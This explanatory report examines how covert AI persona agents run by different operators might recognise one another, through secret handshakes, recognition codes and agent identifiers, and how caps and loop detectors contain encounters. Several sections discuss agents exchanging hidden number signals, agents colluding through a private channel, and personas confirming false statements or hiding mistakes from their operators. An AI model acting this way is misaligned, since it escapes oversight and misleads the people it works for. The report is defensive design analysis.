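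To protect members' privacy, Manulis and colleagues propose that the authority approve each pseudonym without seeing it. The authority then could not link a handshake to a particular member. It also could not revoke a member's pseudonyms unless someone told it which ones to revoke, and it could still create phantom members.

A neutral body, like the collector in the private matching protocol, could act as the authority, or each operator could issue keys to its own personas. Ateniese's protocol in *Secret Handshakes with Dynamic and Fuzzy Matching* lets each party specify the group and role the other must have. The county's persona could look for a fraud persona from the agency, while the agency's persona looked for one from the county.

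This arrangement needs no single authority, but each operator has to know in advance which other groups to accept. An unknown university team would fail the handshake, and the police would continue to treat its persona as a suspect. A failed handshake, like an empty registry search, is therefore only weak evidence that a contact is not another operator's persona.

### Why mimics copy a successful signal

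Game theorists have studied what happens to a recognition signal once others can copy it. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered a population that all uses a stable strategy with poor results. A few newcomers have a signal that puts them at no disadvantage. They use a better strategy with anyone who shows the signal and the old strategy with everyone else. They do as well against the old population as its own members do, and better against each other, so their numbers grow.

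The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows the weakness of this arrangement. With the usual payoffs, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Suppose that everyone used to defect, and that 10 per cent of the population now signals and cooperates with other signallers. An ordinary defector averages 1 point, while a signaller averages

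3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2 points

A mimic who shows the signal and then defects would average

5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4 points

Mimics multiply and drive out the signallers. Robson concluded that signals could produce only temporary cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. If the same players meet repeatedly, he argued, cooperation seems inevitable in the end.

In Wiseman and Yilankaya's model (*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, 1999), a new group with a different signal can emerge after the mimics take over, and cooperate until mimics copy that signal too. They calculated that cooperation would occur half the time on average as new strategies became extremely rare. The abstract of the journal version makes the weaker claim that it would occur a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations, cooperation could last for long periods, and it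 generally did better when mutual cooperation yielded much more than mutual defection and betrayal brought little extra gain.

The main danger for covert operators is that a criminal learns the police's signal. The criminal would gain a lot, because every persona that recognised the signal would leave them alone. Requiring a reply that depends on a secret key prevents the criminal from copying the signal after seeing it, but they could still produce a valid reply with a stolen key or a corrupt member's help. Operators can reduce the criminal's gain by pausing the conversation after a successful signal and telephoning the other operator's duty desk before they drop the investigation.

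### Programs that knew each other by their opening moves

In 2004, researchers held a computer tournament to mark the twentieth anniversary of two well-known earlier ones. Programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other, and random noise occasionally changed a move. The new rules also let researchers enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton won, as Rogers, Dash and colleagues describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007).

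The Southampton programs could communicate only through their moves, so they began each game with an agreed sequence of seven moves. Ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated from then on. If they recognised their team's leader, they kept cooperating while the leader defected and collected 5 points a round. They always defected against programs they did not recognise. The team entered four groups of 28 programs, and the winning leader scored 13 per cent more than the best competing program.

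For the 2005 tournament, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and many more researchers entered teams. Southampton still won the noisy version by 5 per cent, using a 15-move sequence that could survive more errors.

The programs also had a defence against mimics. After recognising a teammate, an ordinary member checked whether the other program played as a teammate would, and began defecting if it did not. The leaders used a separate opening sequence, which a rival had little chance to learn because each pair of programs met only once. Covert personas would lack the protection of single meetings, because suspects can meet several personas and share the transcripts.

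### The arithmetic of a ten-move code

Suppose two agents recognise each other by a sequence of ten moves, each either "cooperate" or "defect". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sequences, so a stranger who moves at random matches the code once in 1,024 games. If noise changes 10 per cent of moves, a real partner completes the code without an error only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

of the time. Accepting one wrong move raises this to

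0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 74 per cent

But the agents now accept 11 sequences: the code itself and the ten versions with one wrong move. A stranger who moves at random therefore passes in 11 of 1,024 games on average, or about 1.1 per cent.

| Wrong moves accepted | One partner passes | Both partners pass | Random stranger passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 74% | 54% | 1.1% |
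| 2 | 93% | 86% | 5.5% |

Recognition is mutual only if both partners pass, so noise is more damaging than the second column suggests. Southampton's 15-move sequence could correct up to three errors, and Rogers and colleagues calculated that two teammates would recognise each other 89 per cent of the time. Without error correction, a sequence of that length would have worked only about 4 per cent of the time.

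The best number of errors to accept also depends on how often colleagues meet. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 contacts are colleagues. If it accepts one wrong move, about 74 colleagues and 106 strangers pass, so only 41 per cent of those who pass are colleagues. If it requires a perfect match, about 35 colleagues and ten strangers pass. The share of colleagues rises to 78 per cent, but the agent misses most of its colleagues.

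Programs outside the group do not choose their moves at random. One that always cooperates, for example, would match a code of ten cooperative moves every time, so the Southampton team tested its codes against common strategies before choosing them.

In an online conversation, text usually arrives intact, but a language model may rephrase an agreed sentence, or a supervisor may edit it. Software that sends a keyed reply separately from the model's messages avoids this problem and the trade-off in the table. If the reply is 128 random-looking bits, a stranger has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing it.

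### Whether language models recognise their own kind

Two persona agents might not need an agreed signal if language models could recognise copies of themselves. The evidence for this ability is mixed. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) summarises earlier research by others. In one study, language models could to some extent distinguish their own text from that of other models and people. In another, researchers asked models to pick out their own answer to a question from several. No model succeeded consistently, and the models seemed to choose whichever answer they rated best. These studies used models that are now several generations old.

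Long and Teplica tested how models behave when told they are playing against themselves, but did not test recognition itself. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If both put in everything, each received 16 points, compared with 10 if both kept everything. But each contributed point returned only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

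GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In half of the games, the researchers told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other half, they falsely told it that its opponent was the same model as itself.

| Average change in contribution when told "yourself" | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both told to favour the common good | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
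| Both told to favour themselves | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The second row contradicts a sentence in the paper's text, which says that contributions fell in both cases.

The effect depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers reworded them, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons, 34 of the 36 differences were smaller than one point, compared with ten in the original games. The repetition may have made the models suspicious. In one original game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained that it was receiving the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent's identity.

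In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the 16 models in one comparison cooperated with real copies of themselves about as often as with other models, or more often. They need not have recognised the copies. A model that starts by cooperating and then repeats its opponent's previous move will keep cooperating with a copy, because the copy does the same.

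*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) matched language models against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the models detected a change of strategy within a few rounds. They might therefore notice an agent that fakes the signal and then defects. But a criminal posing as a police persona may do nothing suspicious after the signal except ask to be left alone.

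Even perfect self-recognition would not reliably show whose side an agent is on, because a police force and a fraudster can use the same model and two police forces can use different ones. In Long and Teplica's experiment, a false statement about the opponent changed the models' behaviour, so a fraudster's agent might gain an advantage just by claiming to be a copy.

### Messages made of numbers

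Language models might also develop signals of their own. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents exchange messages before choosing their moves in four games. Each message was ten numbers with no agreed meaning. Both agents in a pair used the same model, which was GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish.

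In single-round games, the five most common decimal numbers made up 65 to 100 per cent of what the agents sent, and the most common were usually points or penalties from the game's rules. In one game, a cooperative GPT-4o agent often repeated 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, and its selfish partner repeated 5, the reward for exploiting a cooperator.

The recipients' choices were related to the numbers they received in 21 of the 60 combinations of model, game and personality that the researchers could test in single-round games, compared with about three expected by chance. When the researchers substituted truly random numbers, they found no relation in any of 53 combinations. But they found a relation in 23 of 57 combinations when they had asked the sender only for random numbers, without mentioning communication. A recipient can therefore react to an unintended signal.

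The effect on cooperation varied by model. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53 per cent of the time after exchanging decimal numbers and 2 per cent after exchanging words. For selfish GPT-4o agents, words raised cooperation from zero to 14 per cent, while numbers did not increase it.

The numbers did not have a reliable meaning either. In another game, a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent made the same exchange in 18 of 50 runs, and the cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of them and defected in nine. Such improvised signals would be useless for identifying colleagues. The agents had also been instructed to exchange numbers, so the experiment does not show that they would do so unprompted.

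### Whether recognition would help agents collude

A hidden channel that helps agents avoid collisions could also help them collude. The Southampton programs used recognition to benefit their leader and harm everyone else. Propaganda agents from different groups could also use a recognition signal to coordinate, since the agents in the University of Southern California's simulation needed to know little more than who their teammates were. Persona agents might also confirm each other's false statements or hide mistakes from their operators.

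Agents may be able to collude without a separate communication channel. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) examines how learning programs could come to collude through their moves alone in a tournament where the winner gets everyone's points.

The added danger depends on who is colluding. Operators who want to collude can already phone each other, and the design of secret handshakes has been public since 2003, so police use of them would give these operators little new. Agents that work against their own operators are a greater concern, because a handshake could give them a private connection they would otherwise lack. The protocol of Balfanz and colleagues lets two members create a shared key for encrypting later messages.

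Personas do not need that key to avoid a collision. An operator could run the handshake in a separate program that discards the key and tells only the duty desk whether the contact passed. The language model would never handle the keys or see the result, and staff would decide whether to stop the conversation. Auditors could inspect this program more easily than interpret a language model's messages. The safeguard would fail if an operator secretly changed the program, so someone outside the operator's organisation would have to check the version in use.

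Secret handshakes also make later investigation harder by design. Either member could have invented the whole record of a handshake, so the record does not prove to anyone else that the other was a member. This protects a persona if its partner's keys leak, but it would hinder a court trying to find out which police forces had been in contact. Each operator could deposit a signed record with an independent supervisor at the time of the handshake, but the supervisor would then hold sensitive information.

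Monitoring can add some protection. Buscemi and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in the messages themselves, because agents' numbers differed from truly random ones in all four models, while the effects on behaviour varied. A monitor could not tell from an unreadable message alone whether it was an approved handshake, so operators could allow handshakes only through the audited program and investigate any other unreadable exchange between agents.

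These controls work for operators that accept supervision, but would not restrain propagandists or criminals. For supervised operators, the remaining risk is probably acceptable if a handshake reveals only a match and staff decide what to do next. Letting agents talk privately after recognising each other would add much more risk and do little to prevent collisions. An openly verifiable identifier would remove the need for a hidden channel, but it would expose any persona that displayed it.

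## Identifiers for AI agents and duties to disclose them

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that links an AI agent to its operator or to a record about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a car's number plate, which a registry can connect with a driver. Most identifiers are designed for agents that work openly, such as shopping assistants. A persona agent cannot display even an anonymous identifier, because the person it pretends to be would not have one.

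### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier that is a unique string with two parts, one for the AI system and one for the instance, which is roughly one conversation with one user. The identifier can have further information attached, such as safety documents, past incidents, or the identifiers of other agents that the instance has started. The company that runs the system would issue the identifier, because its software detects when a new conversation begins.

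A police persona that talks to ten suspects might therefore have ten identifiers, and its operator would have to link them to one persona. If the operator ran the model on its own hardware, no outside company would issue the identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for such cases, like the one that issues security certificates to websites.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a model's digital fingerprint or version number as a partial identifier, because every agent built from the same release shares it. The agents of two police forces that bought the same product could look identical. The paper favors identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central provider and so would suit operators who don't trust a common issuer. But a fraudster can generate one too, so by itself such an identifier shows only that several messages came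 from the same source.

The recipient has to check that nobody altered the identifier in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent in the conversation. An encrypted connection provides the first check. For the second, the issuer adds a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify with the issuer's public key but that only the holder of the matching private key can produce. The third check guards against a fraudster who copies a genuine identifier and attaches it to another agent. The issuer can prevent this by binding the identifier to each message the agent sends.

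The recipient also has to trust the issuer, because cryptography cannot guarantee that the issuer is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. An earlier study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A scheme for approved persona agents could similarly attract dishonest operators if its staff approved every application.

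### Signed requests from bots

Websites can already check one kind of identifier, called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request it sends to a website. The signature covers the website's name, the address of the keys, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
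3. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and, if it is valid, treats the address as the sender's identity.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message, not who operates the agent or whether the agent is honest. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an operator can reduce the risk further by also signing the exact page address.

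An operator withdraws a key by deleting it from the published list. But websites keep copies of the list to save time, and a deleted key still works on each website until its copy expires. The draft's example allows a website to keep its copy for 24 hours. If an operator deletes a stolen key at 9 a.m. on Monday, a website that refreshed its copy a minute earlier could accept the thief's requests until almost 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The protocol provides no way to warn websites sooner.

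Meunier works for the internet company Cloudflare and Major for Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's page for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, and the hosting company Vercel, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business check signatures.

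Web Bot Auth could provide an identifier that only the platform sees, because the signature goes to the website and not to its other users. If the county's police agent signed its requests to a forum while posing as a retired teacher, the forum's server could recognise it as a police agent, but readers would see only the teacher's posts. This would be an unusual use, because the protocol is meant for publicly discoverable identities, and the draft describes it as the wrong choice for an agent that does not want to identify itself.

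### The American standards initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identity for agents more generally. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

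Twelve days before the launch, NIST published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still at the planning stage when Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* announced a talk about the responses. NIST has since discussed agent identity in blog posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October.

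The project would not help much with collisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project does not aim to identify outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. Another operator's persona is such an agent. A police force could use the project to keep track of its own agents, but not to recognise a neighbouring force's.

US agencies cannot reliably identify one another's AI agents. In August 2026 the intelligence official Doug Cossa called for AI agents to have digital identities and said the government had no unified system for establishing them across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether agent identifiers would work at scale.

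### Who should see the identifier

How an identifier affects covert work depends on who can see it. Suppose the county's agent is posing as a retired teacher and the national agency's agent as a widowed engineer. They meet on a forum, and each suspects the other of fraud.

If two AI agents operating under false identities have identifiers that everyone can see, their operators' software can end the conversation between them after the first message. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that detecting risks between agents may require identifiers that other agents can see. But real fraudsters can see these identifiers too and will avoid both agents, so neither can be used covertly.

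If the identifiers are visible only to the forum's owner, the personas can stay undercover. The owner's software can detect when two identified personas are talking to each other and alert both operators. It can also detect when both are writing to the same suspect, which reveals duplicated effort.

The platform's owner can no longer observe the personas when they move elsewhere. In CHATTERBOX's 28-day conversation, the scammer asked to leave Truth Social after five days, so Truth Social could have observed less than a fifth of the exchange. An employee of the platform could also sell the list of personas, and some operators would not trust a company based abroad.

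In a third arrangement, a court or neutral body keeps the record and opens it only for a good reason. Chan and colleagues compare this to an internet provider that reveals a customer's identity for a criminal investigation. Such a record would not stop the teacher and the engineer from deceiving each other, but it would let a court later learn which messages came from a persona. In the NPD case, a record of informants could have settled some of the judges' doubts about the quotations. To prevent harm, the neutral body would have to answer operators' questions during the conversation, as the collector does in the private matching protocol.

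| Who sees the identifier | Collisions | Deception spirals | Duplicated effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Prevents them, but ends the disguise | Prevents them, but ends the disguise | Ends it only because targets avoid both agents |
| The platform | Prevents them while both personas use that platform | Can stop them after the first messages | Reveals it if both personas write to the same account |
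| A court or neutral body | Limits the damage afterwards, or prevents them if the body answers questions at once | Stops them only if the body answers questions at once | Reveals it only if the record includes targets |

All the entries are for the case where both operators take part. They are inferred from how each arrangement works, because nobody has published a trial of any of the arrangements with persona agents.

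Since 2014, British police have had to notify an independent commissioner when they authorise a human officer to work undercover, and they need approval to continue for more than 12 months. The rule is meant to supervise officers' conduct, but it shows that police can tell an outside body about covert work without publishing it.

### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk category.

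Shortly before then, on 27 July 2026, an EU amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force but left the start date of this duty unchanged, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. It also gave providers whose generative AI systems were already in use until 2 December 2026 to start labelling their output, as EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* notes.

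Article 50 makes an exception for AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. A police force could therefore use an undisclosed AI persona to investigate fraud if national law authorised it. The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report a crime, so a chatbot that takes crime reports would have to disclose that it is an AI.

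The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, an exemption that could cover an intelligence service's personas. It also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that built its own persona might rely on this, but a team that gave a commercial chatbot a false biography would have a weaker case. Article 50 has no general exception for banks or volunteers who waste scammers' time.

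The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI would prevent few collisions even if everyone complied, because police personas are the most likely to be exempt. The duty exists to protect people, so it does not require one agent to tell another who operates it. If a persona disclosed that it was an AI, the other operator still would not know whether it belonged to a fraudster, a university or another police force.

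### American state laws

State laws on undisclosed bots are narrower. California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. The law would probably cover a propagandist's persona that campaigns for a candidate, but generally not a police persona that only collects information about a suspect.

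Other states have focused on consumers. Utah passed a law in 2024 that requires businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to generative AI if the customer asks, and in 2025 it narrowed the general duty to cases where the customer's request is clear and unambiguous. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if the consumers might otherwise reasonably mistake it for a human.

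If police personas had to answer truthfully when asked whether they were AI, suspects could easily expose them by asking at the start of every conversation. The same question would end an encounter between two personas run by law-abiding operators, but criminals' agents would lie.

### How platforms treat covert government accounts

Facebook has long objected to police profiles with false names. In 2018, after learning about the Memphis police department's "Bob Smith" profile, it disabled the fake police accounts it had found and told the department to stop using them. It sent a similar demand to the Los Angeles police in 2021. Facebook's rules require people to use the name they go by in everyday life, and the company says this applies to police officers too.

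These rules make it difficult for Facebook to keep a confidential list of personas. A police force that registered a persona would be admitting that it had broken them. Facebook would then have to either remove the account or make an exception, and its users might object if they learned of the exception.

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook, removed accounts that had spread pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia under false identities. *Unheard Voice* (2022), a report by the social network analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the accounts, some of which posed as independent news outlets. The campaigns had run for almost five years, but fewer than a fifth of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later linked the network on its services to people associated with the US military.

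According to a September 2022 *Washington Post* report, Facebook had warned the Pentagon in 2020 that if the company could detect such accounts, America's adversaries could too. The Pentagon ordered a review of its covert online operations after the removals. This suggests that hiding accounts from the platform protects them less than operators may assume, although nobody knows how many similar accounts escaped detection.

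*The Intercept* reported in December 2022 that the US military's Central Command had also sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts in 2017 and asked for special treatment for some of them. Twitter protected the accounts from its spam filters. Some of them had been open about their link to the US government but later concealed it. A platform that agrees to keep a list of government accounts therefore also needs to check what they do afterwards.

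Removing a persona can confuse another operator. If Facebook deletes the county's retired-teacher persona while the agency is investigating it, the agency may conclude that a fraudster has fled. In 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, proposed that when Facebook removes a police account, it notify the users who had interacted with it. Such a notice would correct the agency's mistake but also warn the county's real suspects.

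### Whether to permit personas at all

Civil liberties groups object to police personas for reasons largely unrelated to collisions. Dave Maass, who investigates surveillance technology for the EFF, told 404 Media that Overwatch tried to solve ill-defined problems. He saw no reason to worry about escorts or college protesters, and asked whether the product was effective at anything except violating protesters' right to free speech. Criminal Legal News also cites the risk of entrapment, in which police induce someone to commit a crime they otherwise would not have.

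Some conservatives share these concerns. *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, an opinion column on the right-wing site The Blaze, calls for robust constitutional safeguards. The protest personas in the product's catalogue are the strongest evidence for limits. Protest is usually legal, so a persona that befriends protesters may collect information about many people the police have no grounds to suspect.

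Supporters point to crimes such as online child abuse and human trafficking, which investigators can hardly observe without false identities. Massive Blue markets Overwatch as a way for a small force to do the work of a larger one. Overwatch's early record does little to support this claim, but LURE's results suggest that persona agents can be effective.

A complete ban on AI personas would prevent encounters between those of law-abiding operators, but human undercover police officers would still meet criminals' agents. A narrower rule could forbid personas aimed at political activity and require grounds for suspicion in other cases. Fewer personas would mean fewer encounters. If ten operators each reduced their personas from 50 to 25, the number of possible cross-operator pairs would fall by three quarters, from 112,500 to 28,125.

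Chan and colleagues argue that an agent can be linked to a legal identity without making that identity public, which supports permitting personas but requiring their registration. The Justice Department's 2014 order to use DICE took a similar approach. Registration makes an operator answerable for its personas and gives other operators someone to call. It does not resolve the EFF's objection, because a registered persona can spy on protesters just as well as an unregistered one. To meet that objection, registration would have to come with limits on whom a persona may approach.

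Intelligence services are the most likely to reject any shared record, as the German government's secrecy about its fake accounts suggests. Their case for refusing is strongest when a small service operates on a small platform, or when a persona's records could lead to a human officer.

The objection to a sealed register is weaker for a police persona that runs on a commercial AI model. The model's provider must process every message the persona receives, and the platform has the persona's account details, so two outside companies may already hold more than the register would need. A service that runs its own model avoids involving a provider, but the platform still has the account details. For most police forces, the risk of a neutral body holding a short record seems acceptable, though an intelligence service may reasonably prefer encrypted matching.

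### Operators who will not register

Criminals and foreign propagandists will not register their personas. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to ordinary people, 50 are personas from cooperative operators and 50 are hostile agents. If all the cooperative operators register their personas, an investigator who can check identifiers can exclude those 50 accounts. The other 950 still include one hostile agent for every 18 people. A missing identifier does not help the investigator tell a hostile agent from a person, because neither has one.

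Meunier and Major draw the same conclusion about unsigned web requests. Most requests have no signature, so a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is human, automated or trying to hide. Similarly, police should not treat a missing identifier as a sign of guilt.

The check can still make an investigator's other evidence more useful. In the earlier gun example, with one decoy for every two offenders, the chance that a stranger was an offender could never exceed two thirds. If 47 per cent of decoys had identifiers that the department could check, and the stranger had none, the limit would rise to

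10 / (10 + 5 × 0.53) ≈ 79 per cent

If 90 per cent of decoys were registered, it would be about 95 per cent. The department would still need evidence from the conversation to tell an offender from an ordinary user.

A stolen or borrowed identifier could do more harm than a missing one. Like a stolen handshake key, it could protect a fraudster unless staff called the operator's duty desk before ruling out the suspect. Chan and colleagues also warn that identifiers should not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation, because the real owner could be accused of an impostor's actions.

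Investigators may be able to trace some unregistered agents through the companies that run their models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using canaries, distinctive pieces of text that the agent reads and the AI company can then search for in its records. A match would lead to the customer who runs the agent. In tests on real agents, canaries made of unusual words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. To counter evasion, the paper proposes canaries based on meaning. These survive rewording, and an agent can filter them out only by doing its own task worse.

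Two police forces could use this method to discover that they were investigating each other, if the AI companies they use agreed to search for the canaries and share the result. The companies would have to verify each request, or a criminal could use the same search to unmask police personas. The method would not work if an operator ran a downloaded model on its own computers, since no company would have records to search.

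## Limits that contain an undetected encounter

Suppose every earlier check has failed. Neither operator has registered its persona, no account appears on both operators' lists, and the agents exchange no signal or identifier. One police force's agent, posing as a buyer of illegal guns, is already talking to another force's agent, posing as a seller. The damage depends on the limits each operator has built into its agent and on how each operator handles the messages afterwards.

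### Caps on messages, time and money

If the two decoys together produce one message every 30 seconds, they produce 2,880 a day. The cost can grow faster than the number of messages, because the software sends the earlier conversation to the language model with every reply. If each message is 50 tokens long and the software always sends the whole conversation, the models have read

50 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

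tokens of earlier messages by the time they write message *n*.

| Messages | Time | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 0.25 million |
| 500 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 6.2 million |
| 2,880 | 24 hours | 207 million |

Software that summarises older messages would read far fewer tokens, but the operators would still be paying for a worthless conversation.

A message cap stops the exchange even if only one operator has set it, because a conversation needs two participants. If the buyer may send any one contact 20 messages a day, and the seller answers each of them once, the daily total falls from 2,880 to 40. However, a real seller who wants to agree a deal that night may go elsewhere, and one who notices that the buyer always falls silent after 20 messages may suspect that the buyer is software. Varying the cap from day to day would make the pattern less obvious.

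Choosing a time limit is harder. A one-week limit would have ended CHATTERBOX's 28-day conversation before the scammer brought up the trading app.

Human undercover work has had similar limits for decades. Under the version of *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations* that John Ashcroft signed, an FBI field office could approve an operation for six months and renew it for six more. It needed headquarters' approval to spend more than $50,000, or $100,000 in drug cases. Officials considering a renewal had to ask whether the operation had produced the expected results. *Guidelines on Undercover Operations* (2010) sets similar limits for investigators who work for US inspectors general. Six months is far too long for software, since two decoys could exchange more than 500,000 messages in that time. A persona's operator would have to check the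 results much sooner, perhaps after 100 messages.

Spending caps have been tested directly on AI agents, though not on persona agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, the worst of which cost one user about $2,150. Khan looked for such cases, so the number does not show how common they are. In Khan's tests, a four-line counter kept a single agent within its budget in all 30 runs. When several agents drew on one budget at the same time without coordination, they overspent in all 30 runs.

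The second result matters to an operator whose 50 personas share one account. Suppose $10 remains and two personas check the balance at once. Each sees $10 and spends $8, so together they spend $16. A lock makes one persona wait until the other has finished, and with a proper lock Khan's agents never overspent. Khan also warns that spending counters are unreliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit does not cover. For those models, the operator should rely mainly on the provider's own controls.

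### Stopping rules that the model controls

If an operator instead told its persona to end any unproductive conversation, the stopping point would depend on the language model's judgment, while the other decoy's messages gave it reasons to continue.

Agents that cooperate openly already have trouble stopping. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) found circular exchanges and escalating token use across seven multi-agent systems. It also cites research in which planted instructions drove agents into endless loops more than 80 per cent of the time. A suspect who recognised a persona could use such instructions to exhaust its budget.

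Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no cap on turns, and in 26 of the 68 the model's own output controlled whether the loop ended. One loop, in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, prompted the model for a real answer whenever it returned an empty one, with no limit on attempts.

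Fewer than 1 per cent of the projects had a confirmed loop, but that is probably an undercount because the search covered only faults visible in the code. It left out agents that keep talking without making progress for other reasons. The search also identified loops that could run forever, without observing whether they did.

Hou and colleagues note that a cap on an inner step does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting that step. A persona agent could have this fault if its software counted messages separately in each chat, because the count would return to zero when the two decoys moved from a forum to a private messenger. The operator therefore needs a cap for each contact across all channels and another for the persona as a whole. The surrounding software should enforce both caps, so that the model cannot change them.

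Most research on failures between agents has studied teams with a shared task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in multi-round discussions that ended in wrong answers, and recommends testing the classification in more open-ended deployments. An encounter between two decoys that deceive each other is even less like the conditions studied, so this research supports having caps but does not show where to set them.

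### Detecting repetition

A loop detector can end a pointless exchange before it reaches the cap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple version that hashes each action and stops the agent if the same hash appears too often in recent steps. This works for an agent that keeps making the same database query, but it can miss a loop between two chatting personas because they rarely repeat themselves word for word.

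*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on conversations between two models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2. The models received an opening sentence and no instructions, and each wrote 25 messages. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models became repetitive. One conversation began with train stations at night and ended with a list of local shops that the speaker liked to visit.

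The detector compared each message with the one before it and reported a loop when the difference stayed small for three steps in a row. The clearest signal came from comparing meanings. Software turned each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had lists pointing in similar directions, and calculated

distance = 1 − (*s*₁ · *s*₂) / (|*s*₁| × |*s*₂|)

If each message is represented by a list of two numbers, the cosine distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, which means the messages are almost the same. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 1, which means the messages are unrelated. Cosine distance can match "That sounds lovely, tell me more" with "How wonderful, I'd like to hear the rest", even though they share no words.

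Both models were small, and neither had been trained to follow instructions, so persona agents built on current models will probably repeat themselves less. Maiti and colleagues set the detector's thresholds by comparing its results with conversations they had labelled by hand. An operator would have to do the same for its own personas.

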